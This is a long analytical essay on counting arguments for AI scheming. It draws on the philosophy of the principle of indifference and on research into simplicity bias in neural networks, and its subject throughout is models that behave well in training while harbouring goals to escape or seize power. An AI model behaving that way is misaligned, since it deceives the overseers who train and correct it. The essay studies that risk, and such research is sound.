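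Byrnes's argument depends on two conditions. The AI must be able to deceive effectively, which he thinks we assume as soon as we discuss very powerful AI. Scheming must also be a good strategy whatever the goal is, so that every goal is compatible with good behaviour in training. He agreed that counting arguments are negligible evidence for doom if something else rules out such scheming. Like Hubinger, he said that a bias towards fast computation would count against schemers, though perhaps only infinitesimally. Davis replied that the review had assumed networks have such a bias, and cut its score for the post from +9 to +1.

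Another commenter told Davis to weight each goal by its complexity and then count. Davis asked what the counting would add after the weighting. Most lottery tickets lose, so ours probably will too, because every ticket has the same chance of winning. But suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible value of the bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The commenter answered that one multiplies the number of possibilities by their relative probabilities, and that AIs end up with the wrong goals under every reasonable way of assigning those probabilities.

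I think Davis is right that the number of goals alone is not evidence of which goals training finds, and Byrnes is right that one can still count something, in his case memories. Short strings have an advantage in his count because it treats all memories as equally likely. But the argument needs the commenter's claim about every reasonable weighting, which still has to be shown, and Davis asked why that claim wouldn't also rule out the things that deep learning does well. For example, chatbots follow instructions in other languages even when developers fine-tuned them on instructions in English.

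Davis's other example was the agent that ran to the right instead of toward the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, although astronomically many strange rules would also have fit the altered episodes. Byrnes thinks this worked largely because the agent was far too simple to scheme. An agent that runs to the right loses reward when the coin is elsewhere, whereas a schemer would get the coin.

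## Which space should indifference range over?

Byrnes counted memories as if they were all equally likely, and the parody about overfitting counts functions the same way. Both counts use the principle of indifference, but they give different results because the principle doesn't specify how to divide up the possibilities. Philosophers and statisticians were arguing about this problem long before anyone trained a neural network, and several of them proposed rules for choosing the right division. We can try those rules on AI models.

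### One question with several answers

In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed a problem about chords, which are straight lines joining two points on a circle. Draw a circle with a radius of 10 cm and, inside it, an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. Each side of the triangle is about 17.3 cm long. If we draw a chord at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle? It is longer exactly when its midpoint is less than 5 cm from the centre, and there are at least three ways to be indifferent:

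- If the chord's distance from the centre is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 cm, the probability is 1/2.
- If we fix one end of the chord and the other end is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, it has to land on the opposite third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
- If the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle, it has to land in an inner circle with a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

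The philosopher Bas van Fraassen uses a simpler example in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we want the probability that a cube's edge is 1 cm or less. Indifference over edge length gives 1/2. For the same cubes, indifference over face area gives 1/4, because the faces can be up to 4 cm² and a 1 cm edge gives a face of 1 cm². Indifference over volume gives 1/8, because the volumes can be up to 8 cm³ and a 1 cm edge gives a volume of 1 cm³.

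Bertrand concluded that his question was badly posed, and most later writers agreed that someone has to tell us which quantity is evenly spread. Van Fraassen replies that this amounts to giving up the principle of indifference, because its purpose was to supply probabilities when we lack that information.

Belrose and Pope also give up the principle of indifference. They point out that we could assign any event a 50% chance by listing the possibilities as "it happens" and "it doesn't". If we were indifferent over the angles at which a die can land, we would expect it to balance on a corner fairly often. They think indifference gives the right answer for dice only because people make dice to land evenly on their faces.

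In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), the physicist Edwin Jaynes thought this reaction went too far. Card players bet money on calculations that treat all deals as equally likely. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell used the same kind of reasoning about molecules to predict how a gas's viscosity depends on its density. The prediction seemed to contradict common sense, but experiments confirmed it. Jaynes wanted a rule that would explain why indifference succeeds in these cases and fails in others.

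### Repairs based on symmetry

Jaynes's rule is to be indifferent between problems instead of events. Bertrand didn't give the circle's size or position, so if his question has a definite answer, that answer must stay the same when we make the circle slightly smaller or move it slightly to one side.

If straws rain down on a floor with a small circle drawn inside a larger one, any straw that crosses the small circle makes a chord of both. If the ends of the chords were evenly spread around the large circle, they wouldn't be evenly spread around the small one, which rules out 1/3. Requiring the same answer for circles of every size still allows any answer of the form (1/2)^q with q positive, including 1/2 (q = 1) and 1/4 (q = 2). But if the midpoints were evenly spread inside one circle, as the answer 1/4 assumes, they wouldn't be evenly spread inside a circle slightly to the side. Jaynes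 showed that only q = 1 gives the same answer for both. He and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and the lengths of 128 chords closely matched his prediction.

This answer applies to straws thrown by someone without the skill to aim at a particular circle. Jaynes acknowledged that a precise machine could produce any distribution of chords. The probability still depends on how the chord is produced. For example, if we pin a pointer to the edge of the circle and spin it, the chord it marks has a 1/3 chance of being longer than the side.

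Van Fraassen applies a similar method to the cubes. If the unit of measurement doesn't matter, probabilities should depend only on ratios, so an edge is as likely to be between 1 and 2 cm as between 2 and 4 cm. The probability that an edge is at most 2 cm, given that it is between 1 and 3 cm, is then log 2 / log 3, or about 63%. The probability that a face is at most 4 cm², given that it is between 1 and 9 cm², is the same. The method doesn't work for the original question because that range went down to zero, so it contains infinitely many halvings that would all need the same probability.

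The ratio rule also fails for mixtures. Suppose a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each, and we want the probability that at least 5 cc is water. Applying the rule to the amount of wine gives 73%, but applying it to the ratio of wine to water gives 50%. Jaynes admitted that he didn't know how to solve a version of this puzzle, and suspected that it leaves too much open for any answer to satisfy all the symmetries.

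Swapping two neurons in a layer of a neural network is one obvious symmetry, because it doesn't change the function. It seems reasonable to require that the swap doesn't change the probabilities either. But this requirement settles very little, because any rule that draws all the weights in a layer independently from the same distribution meets it, however wide the distribution is. For goals, it is hard to see what the symmetry would be. Exchanging "aardvark" for "abacus" leaves the problem unchanged only if we already believe that training treats the two goals alike.

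The statistician Harold Jeffreys (1946), in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, found a more general way to make the choice of description irrelevant. His starting distribution is now called the Jeffreys prior. Its density, as given in EPFL's *Jeffreys prior*, a university reference page, is proportional to

√det I(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters and I(θ) is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the probabilities of the possible observations change as the parameters change. Roughly, a region gets more weight if moving around inside it makes more difference to what we would observe.

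Suppose a coin has an unknown chance p of landing heads, and we want the probability that p is below 1/4. If we are indifferent over p, the answer is 1/4. If we are indifferent over p², the chance of two heads in a row, the answer is 1/16. Jeffreys's formula gives a density over p proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)), and the answer is 1/3 whether we work with p or p².

The formula fails for most neural networks. The determinant is zero wherever some change to the parameters has no effect on the outputs, which in many networks is almost everywhere. Removing the redundant directions first would avoid this, but a function would then no longer gain weight from the many settings that compute it, which is the whole difference between counting parameters and counting functions. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) argue that natural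 gradient descent in effect searches function space, because it uses the Fisher information to adjust its steps. They expect it to reduce error very efficiently and generalize badly.

### Indifference over what explains the rest

In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Michael Huemer (2009) proposed that we should be indifferent over the most basic things that explain the others. This rule seems to apply more directly to AI models.

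For example, suppose somebody draws a marble from a bag containing only red, blue and green marbles, then makes sure a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Indifference over the lamp's state gives a 1/2 chance that it is on, while indifference over the marble's colour gives 1/3. Huemer chooses 1/3 because the marble explains the state of the lamp. Or suppose Sue's 100-mile drive took between one and two hours. Indifference over the duration gives a 1/2 chance that the trip took less than an hour and a half, while indifference over her average speed gives 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3 because her speed explains how long the trip took.

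His example about a brain is closest to the question about AI goals. Scientists have put an artificial brain into one of 4 million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasurable and the rest are neutral. The physical states explain the feelings, so we should spread probability evenly over the states. The probability of pain is then 100,000 out of 4 million, or 2.5%, rather than the 1/3 we would get by treating the three kinds of feeling as equally likely. In the same way, if a network's parameters explain its goals, we should first spread probability over parameter settings and then see which goals they produce.

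Huemer mainly wanted to justify learning from experience. If a process produces either A or B each time, and all sequences of results are equally likely, the next result has a 1/2 chance of being A even after 98 As in a row. A function is also a list of results, one for each input, so a learner that is indifferent over functions learns nothing about inputs it hasn't seen. Huemer instead supposes that the process has a fixed chance of producing A, which explains the sequence, and spreads probability evenly over the possible values of that chance. After i As in a row, the probability of another A is then (i + 1)/(i + 2), or 99% after 98 As.

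Four kinds of things have come up as candidates for counting:

| What we count | Does it explain the network's behaviour? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | No, because the function is the behaviour | We could never learn from examples |
| Programs | Only if the network resembles a computer running random code | Nobody has shown that the resemblance is close enough |
| Goals | Only if the network stores its goal separately from its other abilities | Networks may not work this way |
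| Parameter settings | Yes, given the network's architecture | The answer depends on how the developers set up the parameters |

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose saw no reason to expect Hubinger's reasoning about random strings of code to carry over to neural networks. Huemer's rule doesn't settle their dispute, because a network's behaviour comes from its weights, not from random code. Counting programs could still be useful if it predicted roughly the same results as counting parameters, but someone would have to show that.

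Robert Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, doubts that Huemer's rule settles the cube factory case. Which variable explains the other seems to depend on the machinery. If workers set the length of a cutting tool, edge length explains volume, but if they pour a chosen amount of molten iron into an adjustable mould, volume explains edge length. Someone who knows nothing about the factory can't tell which of these is true.

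Smithson also points out that whatever level we choose, we still have to divide up the possibilities. He compares a process that always has the same chance of producing A with one that had the same chance until now but will never produce A again. Both predict the results so far equally well. If we start by giving them equal probabilities, and treat any other possibilities as patternless, then even after a very long run of As the probability of another A approaches 1/2, not 1.

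A schemer that behaves well until it sees an opportunity poses the same difficulty. If it and an aligned model behave identically in training, the training data can't change the odds between them, so the starting probabilities matter a great deal. Huemer's rule doesn't determine these probabilities, since both of Smithson's hypotheses describe the same level.

A trained network's parameters explain its behaviour, but its starting parameters and the training process explain its trained parameters. To apply the rule strictly, then, we should spread probability over the starting parameters and the other random choices in training, and follow each run to its end. Huemer advises people who don't know the most basic level to use the most basic one they know of, and to revise their probabilities when they discover a more basic one. For neural networks, we already know of a more basic level than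 the trained parameters, but we can't easily calculate what follows from it.

### Do models have a goal slot?

Carlsmith writes, in a passage that Belrose and Pope quote, that some analyses of scheming treat a model as if it had a "goal-achieving engine" and a separate "goal slot". Changing the goal in the slot would immediately make the engine pursue something else. If models worked like this, the goal in the slot would explain their behaviour, and Huemer's rule would let us be indifferent over goals but not over functions. The counting argument for scheming could then survive even though the parody about overfitting fails.

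Belrose later explained that the two of them reject indifference altogether, but attacked this picture because they thought Huemer's rule combined with goal slots was the most plausible way to save the counting argument. They call the belief in such inner goals "goal realism". Their own view, "goal reductionism", is that talk of goals summarizes patterns of behaviour. On this view, a network learns many habits that are triggered in different situations, and people may or may not find it useful to describe the result as a goal.

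Their practical argument is that a goal slot is inefficient, because training a whole network on a task usually works better than assembling one from reusable parts. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who says that an engine able to pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current goal and can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal.

Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit inner objective may not be the system's real goal. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They think a more powerful search would find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate, rather than make the system ruthless about avoiding lawsuits. The classifier learned from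 ordinary records of past operations, so there is no reason to expect it to give its best scores to blackmail or hacking.

This example shows that having an inner objective isn't enough to produce a schemer. It is weaker evidence about systems that can plan and understand what their objectives refer to, because the hospital system only chooses from a list. Belrose and Pope expect the same result with more realistic inner searches, because these would also use an internal classifier's scores to pick among computations.

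Their philosophical argument responds to an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Where most small black dots are flies, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots will snap at the same things, so Fodor argued that natural selection can't favour one over the other. He took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope agree with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg that Fodor went wrong by assuming there is an exact fact about what a frog aims at. They conclude that evolution and SGD only have to produce systems that behave correctly in the situations those systems are likely to meet, which is easier than what Fodor thought was required.

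I think this changes the question about schemers without answering it. After training, a model may meet situations that never came up during it, including chances to escape or seize power. We can drop the word "goal" and ask how the model will behave in those situations. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which patterns in a model's training data will dominate in unfamiliar conditions. But their objection does remove one reason for giving equal probability to "aardvark", "abacus" and "helpfulness", since the network may contain nothing that could hold each of these words equally easily.

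Carlsmith can accept much of this, because his hazy argument doesn't need a goal slot. But if there are no goal slots, he needs another account of the "lots of ways" a model could become a schemer.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post suggested applying indifference to the quantities a network already computes. A capable network probably predicts many long-run outcomes, but it needs only one quantity that tracks its reward almost perfectly. If we picked one of its internal quantities at random, we would be much more likely to get one that depends on long-run outcomes than one that tracks reward. But we would have to explain why training would pick a motive at random from these quantities, when one that tracks reward has an obvious advantage. The commenter accepted that a direct desire for good performance might have as much weight as all the long-run goals combined.

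### Initialization as a known chance

Parameter settings have an advantage over the other candidates because developers choose the initialization distribution and write it into their code. We therefore don't need a philosophical rule to determine how likely each region of parameter space is at the start of training.

In the discussion of their post, Belrose argued that the right calculation weights parameter settings by this initialization distribution. Belrose wouldn't call this a counting argument, because it doesn't use indifference, but conceded that the difference might be a matter of terminology. The calculation is like working out the odds for a loaded die when we know how it is loaded.

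The Principal Principle is the rule that we should match our beliefs to known chances. Some philosophers have argued that it implies the principle of indifference. If it did, Belrose's distinction would fail. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017), a post on a philosophy blog, argues that their derivation depends on a false condition and that a person can follow known chances without being indifferent about anything else. So someone can rely on the initialization distribution and still consistently refuse to spread probability evenly over goals.

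Using the initialization distribution also solves a technical problem. Scherlis and Belrose found that some regions of parameter space in which networks behave almost identically have infinite ordinary volume. For example, if a pixel is blank in every test image, we can change the weights attached to it to any value without affecting the results. We can't compare two infinite volumes by dividing one by the other, but every region has a finite probability under this distribution because the total is 1.

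Knowing the distribution doesn't make the probabilities easy to calculate. Scherlis and Belrose estimated a chance of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 that a random draw would produce a network almost indistinguishable in its predictions from Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. The simplest estimation method usually gives an answer millions of orders of magnitude too small, so they corrected for this by sampling more heavily in directions where changing the parameters makes little difference. Their estimate covers only the region around one network, while a volume argument about scheming would need the total probability of all schemers that fit the training data and of all aligned models that do.

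Hubinger thinks that counting parameters is right in principle but that nobody understands them well enough yet. This is close to Belrose's view, and a critic of Hubinger's counting argument replied that it was basically their own position. But Belrose also thinks that indifference over anything, including functions, is bad reasoning.

Also, the known chance is for untrained networks. If developers drew random parameters repeatedly until a network happened to fit their training data, the initialization distribution would give the probability of each result. Gradient descent instead starts from one draw and changes the parameters, so those probabilities apply to trained networks only if training reaches each region of parameter space about as often as repeated drawing would.

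### The same unit with different controls

The answer depends on how developers set up the parameters. If b in the payment unit can be only 0 or 1, and no longer −1, six settings fit the two training examples. Four of them compute "always 0", so that function's share falls from 80% to 67%. AND's share falls from 1/15 to zero, because its only setting needed b = −1.

This changes which functions the unit can compute, but the shares can change even when the set of functions stays the same. Let w1, w2 and b again range from −1 to 1, and suppose that a developer replaces b with c³, where c is a new parameter that also ranges from −1 to 1. The unit can still compute the same functions. But spreading probability evenly over c instead of b makes values of b near zero more likely, which changes the shares among the fitting settings.

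| Function that fits | Share if b is evenly spread | Share if c is evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 13/18 (72%) | 22/35 (63%) |
| x2 | 1/9 (11%) | 6/35 (17%) |
| x2 and not x1 | 1/9 (11%) | 6/35 (17%) |
| AND | 1/18 (6%) | 1/35 (3%) |

The chance of getting a unit that releases money on an approval nobody requested rises from 22% to 34%, even though we only relabelled one of the controls. This is the same problem as the cube factory, with b and c in place of edge length and volume.

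Somebody who has to guess how the factory works can't choose between length and volume, but developers know whether their code draws b or c. If it draws c, 22/35 is the correct figure for a unit that they redraw until it fits. Drawing b and drawing c are two different procedures, and we would expect them to give different results. So the question "how much of parameter space do schemers occupy?" has no single answer for neural networks in general.

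Rescaling weights raises another problem. Networks seem to generalize better when training ends at a flat minimum, where small changes to the parameters barely increase the error, than at a sharp one, where the error rises quickly. Scherlis and Belrose consider this tendency fairly robust but cite counterexamples from Dinh and colleagues (2017), who showed that rescaling can make a flat minimum sharp without changing the function the network computes.

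Suppose a tiny network outputs v × max(0, u × x), and we want it to return x whenever x is positive. It does so whenever u and v are both positive and u × v = 1. With u = 1 and v = 1, adding 0.01 to v makes the output 1% too large. With u = 100 and v = 0.01, adding 0.01 to v doubles the output. These two settings compute the same function, but the second is a hundred times as sensitive to v. We therefore can't judge how well a function will generalize from the sharpness around a single setting that computes it.

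The total volume of a function doesn't have this defect, because it includes every setting that computes the function. But it needs a measure that makes large weights improbable. In the tiny network, the settings whose output is within 1% of the right answer form a band that gets thinner as u grows but never ends, and its area is infinite. If u and v are drawn from a normal distribution, the band has a definite probability, but that probability changes with the width of the distribution, so the developers' choice of scale still matters.

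### Are friendly goals rare in every space?

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a May 2026 post, uses Bertrand's chord paradox to argue that nobody should make confident predictions about AI goals from counts. A space of goals may distort the sizes of the regions we care about as badly as the Mercator projection, which makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. The post recommends studying the process that selects AI systems instead.

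A commenter replied that this only moves the problem up a level. The commenter argued that we may not know the right space, but hardly any of the candidates gives a large share to minds that value human happiness, and we would have to build a lot of specific information into a space to make such minds common. The post's writer called this reply a counting argument about counting arguments, open to the same objection.

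The commenter then described a more definite space, all possible weights of a transformer with a quadrillion layers. Some fraction of these settings would produce a superintelligent AI, and a vanishingly small fraction of those AIs would be friendly. The writer agreed that this was a more reasonable starting point than a space of goals, but pointed out that a selection process can reliably produce things that are very rare in the space it searches.

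The commenter's claim is plausible if "friendly" means something specific, but we can infer little about the results of training from rarity in the whole space. Nearly all settings of a large network also fail to produce grammatical English, yet training routinely finds ones that do. We need to know how common friendly models are among those that training could produce. In the payment unit, only one of the 27 original settings computes AND. Its share rises to 1/15 among the settings that fit the first two examples, and to 1/2 once we add the example in which the unit should pay. Aligned models' share could grow in the same way, unless schemers also give the right answer to every new example.

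The two also disagreed about whether to assign a probability at all. The writer was drawn to the idea that some uncertainty is too deep for a single number. The commenter asked whether the writer would accept a bet that paid a billion dollars if superintelligent AI didn't kill everyone and cost one cent if it did. Anyone who takes the bet seems to have some probability in mind. The writer accepted this but felt less willing to bet as the odds approached 50–50. Huemer argues more generally that without starting probabilities, no amount of evidence can make a conclusion probable, because the effect of evidence depends on where we begin.

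As an illustration, the commenter put the chance that a superintelligent network is friendly at about 1 in 10^9999 for a random network, roughly 20% after general training on human data, and perhaps 50% after further training. On these numbers, the odds for a random network may reveal little about the odds for a trained one. The commenter thought that counting arguments are informative to some degree, but that the main task by far is figuring out how the details of training change the odds.

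## Why simple functions take up more parameter space

Nobody can measure the volume of friendly models, but in smaller networks researchers have found that the functions with large volumes are nearly always simple, meaning they have short descriptions. The reason is easiest to see with computer programs, which Hubinger and Byrnes counted in their versions of the argument for scheming.

### Spare bits

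The computer in the addition example ignores whatever follows its program. If it has L bits of memory and the shortest program for some function is k bits long, the other L − k bits can be anything, so at least 2ᴸ⁻ᵏ of the 2ᴸ possible memories compute that function. If all memories are equally likely, the function's probability is at least 2ᴸ⁻ᵏ / 2ᴸ = 2⁻ᵏ.

A 20-bit memory has 1,048,576 possible contents. Here is what two functions get, one with a 5-bit program and one with a 15-bit program:

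| Shortest program | Spare bits | Memories that begin with it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 15 | 32,768 | 1 in 32 |
| 15 bits | 5 | 32 | 1 in 32,768 |

The simpler function is 1,024 times as likely because its program is ten bits shorter. A 30-bit memory would multiply both counts by 1,024 and leave the probabilities unchanged. The figures are minimums, since longer programs may compute the same functions.

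*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025), a post that compares learning with programs to learning with neural networks, points out that counting parameter settings already favors simple functions, so nobody has to add that preference by hand.

The computer needs a way to detect where the program ends, or the remaining bits wouldn't be spare. For example, each program might end with a stop instruction. Then no complete program can be the beginning of another, which limits how many functions can be simple. If all 32 strings of five bits were complete programs, every memory would begin with one of them, and programs longer than five bits could never run.

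Now replace the fixed memory with an endless tape of coin flips, and let the computer be a universal machine, one that can run any program that any other computer can run. The probability that it computes a function f is the sum of

2^(−length of p)

over every program p that computes f. If a function has one program of 5 bits and another of 9 bits, its probability is 1/32 + 1/512, or about 3.3%. Researchers call these probabilities the universal prior, or the Solomonoff prior after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. (A prior is the set of probabilities a learner starts with, before it sees any data.) *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* arrives at the prior by assuming only that our world comes from running uniformly random program code on a universal machine.

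The choice of machine affects the answer, because a program that is short in one programming language can be long in another. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, names this as one of two well-known problems with the prior, along with the fact that no computer can calculate it. But any universal machine can run another machine's programs if we first give it a translator, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to any description. Bushnaq thinks this length is typically small for the machines people are likely to consider.

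Whether the translator is short enough to ignore depends on how much the programs differ in length. If translating in either direction took 10 bits, switching machines could reverse the ranking in the table, giving the first function a 15-bit program and the second a 5-bit one. If the programs differed by thousands of bits, a 10-bit translator couldn't change the ranking. Neth also mentions the standard reply that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulates. That doesn't help when two hypotheses, such as a schemer and an aligned model, fit all the data equally well.

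### Why common functions have short descriptions

The spare-bits argument doesn't apply directly to a network's parameters. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a different result, which Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, had derived for input–output maps in general. If we feed random inputs into a map, the probability P(x) of getting the output x satisfies

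P(x) ≤ 2^(−a·K(x) + b)

where K(x) is an estimate of the description length of x, and a and b depend on the map but not on x. For a neural network, the random inputs are parameter settings and the outputs are functions.

To see why the bound holds, suppose that one in 1,000 random parameter settings computes a certain function. At most 1,000 functions can be that common, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Anyone who knows the network's architecture could therefore rank the functions by probability and identify this one by its place in the top 1,000, which takes about ten bits. In general, a function with probability P can be described in about log₂(1/P) bits, plus the bits that describe the architecture. A function with no short description must therefore be rare.

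This reasoning fails if the architecture is itself complicated, so the bound first requires a map that is much easier to describe than a typical output. Valle Pérez and colleagues think ordinary networks easily meet this condition. A function of seven yes-or-no inputs has 128 outputs to specify, and that number doubles with every extra input, while the description of the network hardly grows. The bound also requires many more parameter settings than functions, a large number of functions, and a nonlinear map. The map must also not mainly produce outputs that only look random, like the digits of π, because any practical estimate of K(x) would be too high for these. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider this last condition the least understood.

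The ranking argument guarantees only that complicated functions are rare, which is weaker than the spare-bits guarantee that simple functions are common. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't prove that any map favours some outputs over others. Even in a map that does favour some outputs, a simple function can have few settings. In the 27-setting payment unit, "x2" is about as simple as a function can be, but only one setting computes it, compared with twelve for "always 0".

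*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* includes an exhaustive count for a larger unit of the same kind, with seven inputs and three bits for each weight and for the bias, which gives 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) settings. In that work, outputs whose probability falls further below the bound generally come from simpler inputs. There are only so many simple inputs, which limits how often the bound can be far too high.

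### Drawing networks at random

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether real networks are biased, using one with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. They drew its parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. Seven inputs allow 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. If all were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly not repeat a function.

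Some functions appeared over and over. The probability of the function in place r of the ranking closely followed

P = 1 / (88.7 × r)

where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸ and not a number that the researchers adjusted to fit the results. The most common function should therefore appear about once in 89 draws, and the hundredth about once in 8,900. Extended to the bottom of the ranking, the formula gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude. The experiment could observe only about ten of these, so the rest is extrapolation. The curve barely changed when the researchers drew the parameters from different distributions.

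They then measured the complexity of the common functions by writing each one as a string of 128 outputs and counting the distinct chunks that a compression algorithm needs to rebuild it, a measure called Lempel-Ziv complexity. Every high-probability function had low complexity. The pattern also held when they measured complexity by the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, or by how often changing one or two inputs changes the output. Complexity measures don't always agree. A string that alternates 0 and 1 has equal numbers of each, which makes it maximally complex by one crude measure, but it compresses very well.

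Larger networks can express too many functions for any to appear twice in a random sample, so the researchers used an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. For a four-layer image network labeling 1,000 photographs, the probability of a set of labels was again strongly related to its complexity. In another test, they replaced a growing share of the correct labels on 10,000 training images with random ones, and the probability that a network with random parameters would produce all the labels fell by many orders of magnitude. A network that memorizes random labels must therefore reach a far smaller region of parameter space than one that learns to recognize the pictures.

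The "volume hypothesis" is the idea that solutions which generalize well occupy a large volume of parameter space. Pakman and colleagues infer that it is best viewed as a consequence of simplicity bias. In their account, generalizing solutions have large volumes because the tasks people care about usually have simple solutions. Results from Valle Pérez and colleagues are consistent with this. Their small network's error on new inputs grew with the complexity of the function it had to learn, and on truly random functions it did no better than guessing.

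### Turning down the simplicity bias

These results don't show that the bias makes networks generalize, since some other property of networks might be responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the journal version of their 2023 paper, by changing the strength of the bias. Their networks again computed functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, and had ten layers of 40 neurons that apply tanh, an S-shaped function. They increased the spread of the random weights, σ, from 1 to 8. A small σ puts the network in an ordered regime, where differences between similar inputs fade as signals pass through the layers, and a large σ puts it in a chaotic regime, where small differences grow.

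The chaotic networks were less biased towards simple functions. This matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If the probability of each one falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found almost exactly this at σ = 1.

If the bias toward simple functions were slightly weaker, the growing number of complex functions would outweigh it. If each function's probability fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead, the functions with complexity 100 would together be 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely as the functions with complexity 0. With 2^(−0.5K), they would be about a quadrillion times as likely. At σ = 8, nearly all draws produce complex functions, even though each of the simplest functions was still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. The average function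 has a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest should appear only about three times in 100 trillion draws.

Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training inputs. When the target function was simple, the σ = 8 networks did much worse on the new inputs than the σ = 1 networks, and typically found functions more complex than the target. The σ = 1 networks typically found functions that were too simple. Both did badly when the target was very complex. Networks that classified handwritten digits and photographs also generalized worse as σ increased.

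This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the bias and generalization changed with it. But a wider spread of starting weights may also change how training proceeds, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the bias. Changing σ hardly affected the bias in networks with ReLU neurons, which output 0 for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise, so how much the parameter distribution matters depends on the architecture.

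Whether a function survives the training data depends on its error rate as well as its volume. A function that is wrong on a fraction e of all inputs has a (1 − e)ᵐ chance of fitting m random examples. If it is wrong on one input in ten, its chance of fitting 64 examples is about 0.12%, so it would need roughly 850 times the volume of the correct function to be equally likely at the end. This is an advantage of nearly ten bits for the correct function. More data makes a function with errors less likely to fit, but it doesn't lower the chance for a function that is never wrong on the kind of input the developers use.

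Most of these experiments used small networks and yes-or-no questions. Mingard and colleagues say that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds to the bias random networks already have.

### When parameters can take any value

Counting works for bits, but most networks have continuous parameters, and the settings that compute one function exactly may have no volume at all. Singular learning theory, which builds on the work of the statistician Sumio Watanabe, deals with this by allowing a small error. Let L(w) be the average error of the network with parameters w. Then V(ε) is the share of parameter space in which L(w) is less than a tolerance ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to

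ε^λ

where λ is the learning coefficient. In bits, log₂(1/V(ε)) grows by about λ each time we halve the tolerance. A small λ means that being more precise costs little.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, w1 and w2, each equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Its output is w1·w2 times its input, and we want the output to always be 0. The error is proportional to (w1·w2)², which is 0 whenever either weight is 0. The zero-error settings form a cross, and near its centre we can move a long way in several directions before the error grows much. The table compares this network with one that ignores w2 and one in which both weights have to be 0 to give zero error.

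| Tolerance ε | Share if the error is w1² | Share if the error is (w1·w2)² | Share if the error is w1² + w2² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 33% | 0.79% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 5.6% | 0.0079% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 0.79% | 0.000079% |
| Learning coefficient λ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the column for w1², the share falls by a factor of 10 whenever the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, so λ = 1/2. In the column for w1² + w2², it falls by a factor of 100, so λ = 1. The exact share for the product is √ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). Each hundredfold drop in tolerance reduces this share by a factor of less than 10, but the factor approaches 10 as ε shrinks. The product therefore has the same learning coefficient as a network with one useless weight. Its volume is larger at every tolerance, but the learning coefficient doesn't reflect this because it measures only how fast volume shrinks.

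In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician, explains that many major theorems in statistics apply to "regular" models, in which different parameters always give different models and every tiny change to the parameters changes the model's predictions. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2. Neural networks are singular, meaning they break these conditions, and their λ can be much smaller than d/2.

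This could favour simple functions. Suppose the network's output is w1·tanh(w2·x) instead. If w1 is 0, the output is 0 whatever w2 is, and if w2 is 0, the output is 0 whatever w1 is. The learning coefficient for "always 0" is 1/2. Any other function this network can compute fixes both weights, apart from flipping both signs together, so its learning coefficient is 1. As the tolerance shrinks, the volume near "always 0" becomes ever larger compared with the volume near any other function. A weight that can vary freely plays the same part as the spare bits in a computer's memory.

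### Paying for a function in bits

Bushnaq uses volume to put an upper bound on a learner's prediction error. He measures error in bits, and a prediction that gives the correct answer probability p adds log₂(1/p) bits. A probability of 1/2 adds one bit, and a probability near 1 adds almost none.

Suppose a learner gives every program the same probability and updates on each answer it sees. If a k-bit program generates the answers, the learner's total error exceeds the program's own by at most k bits, however many predictions it makes. If that program is 5 bits long and always correct, the learner can make the equivalent of five coin-flip guesses in total, and after that it must be nearly always right.

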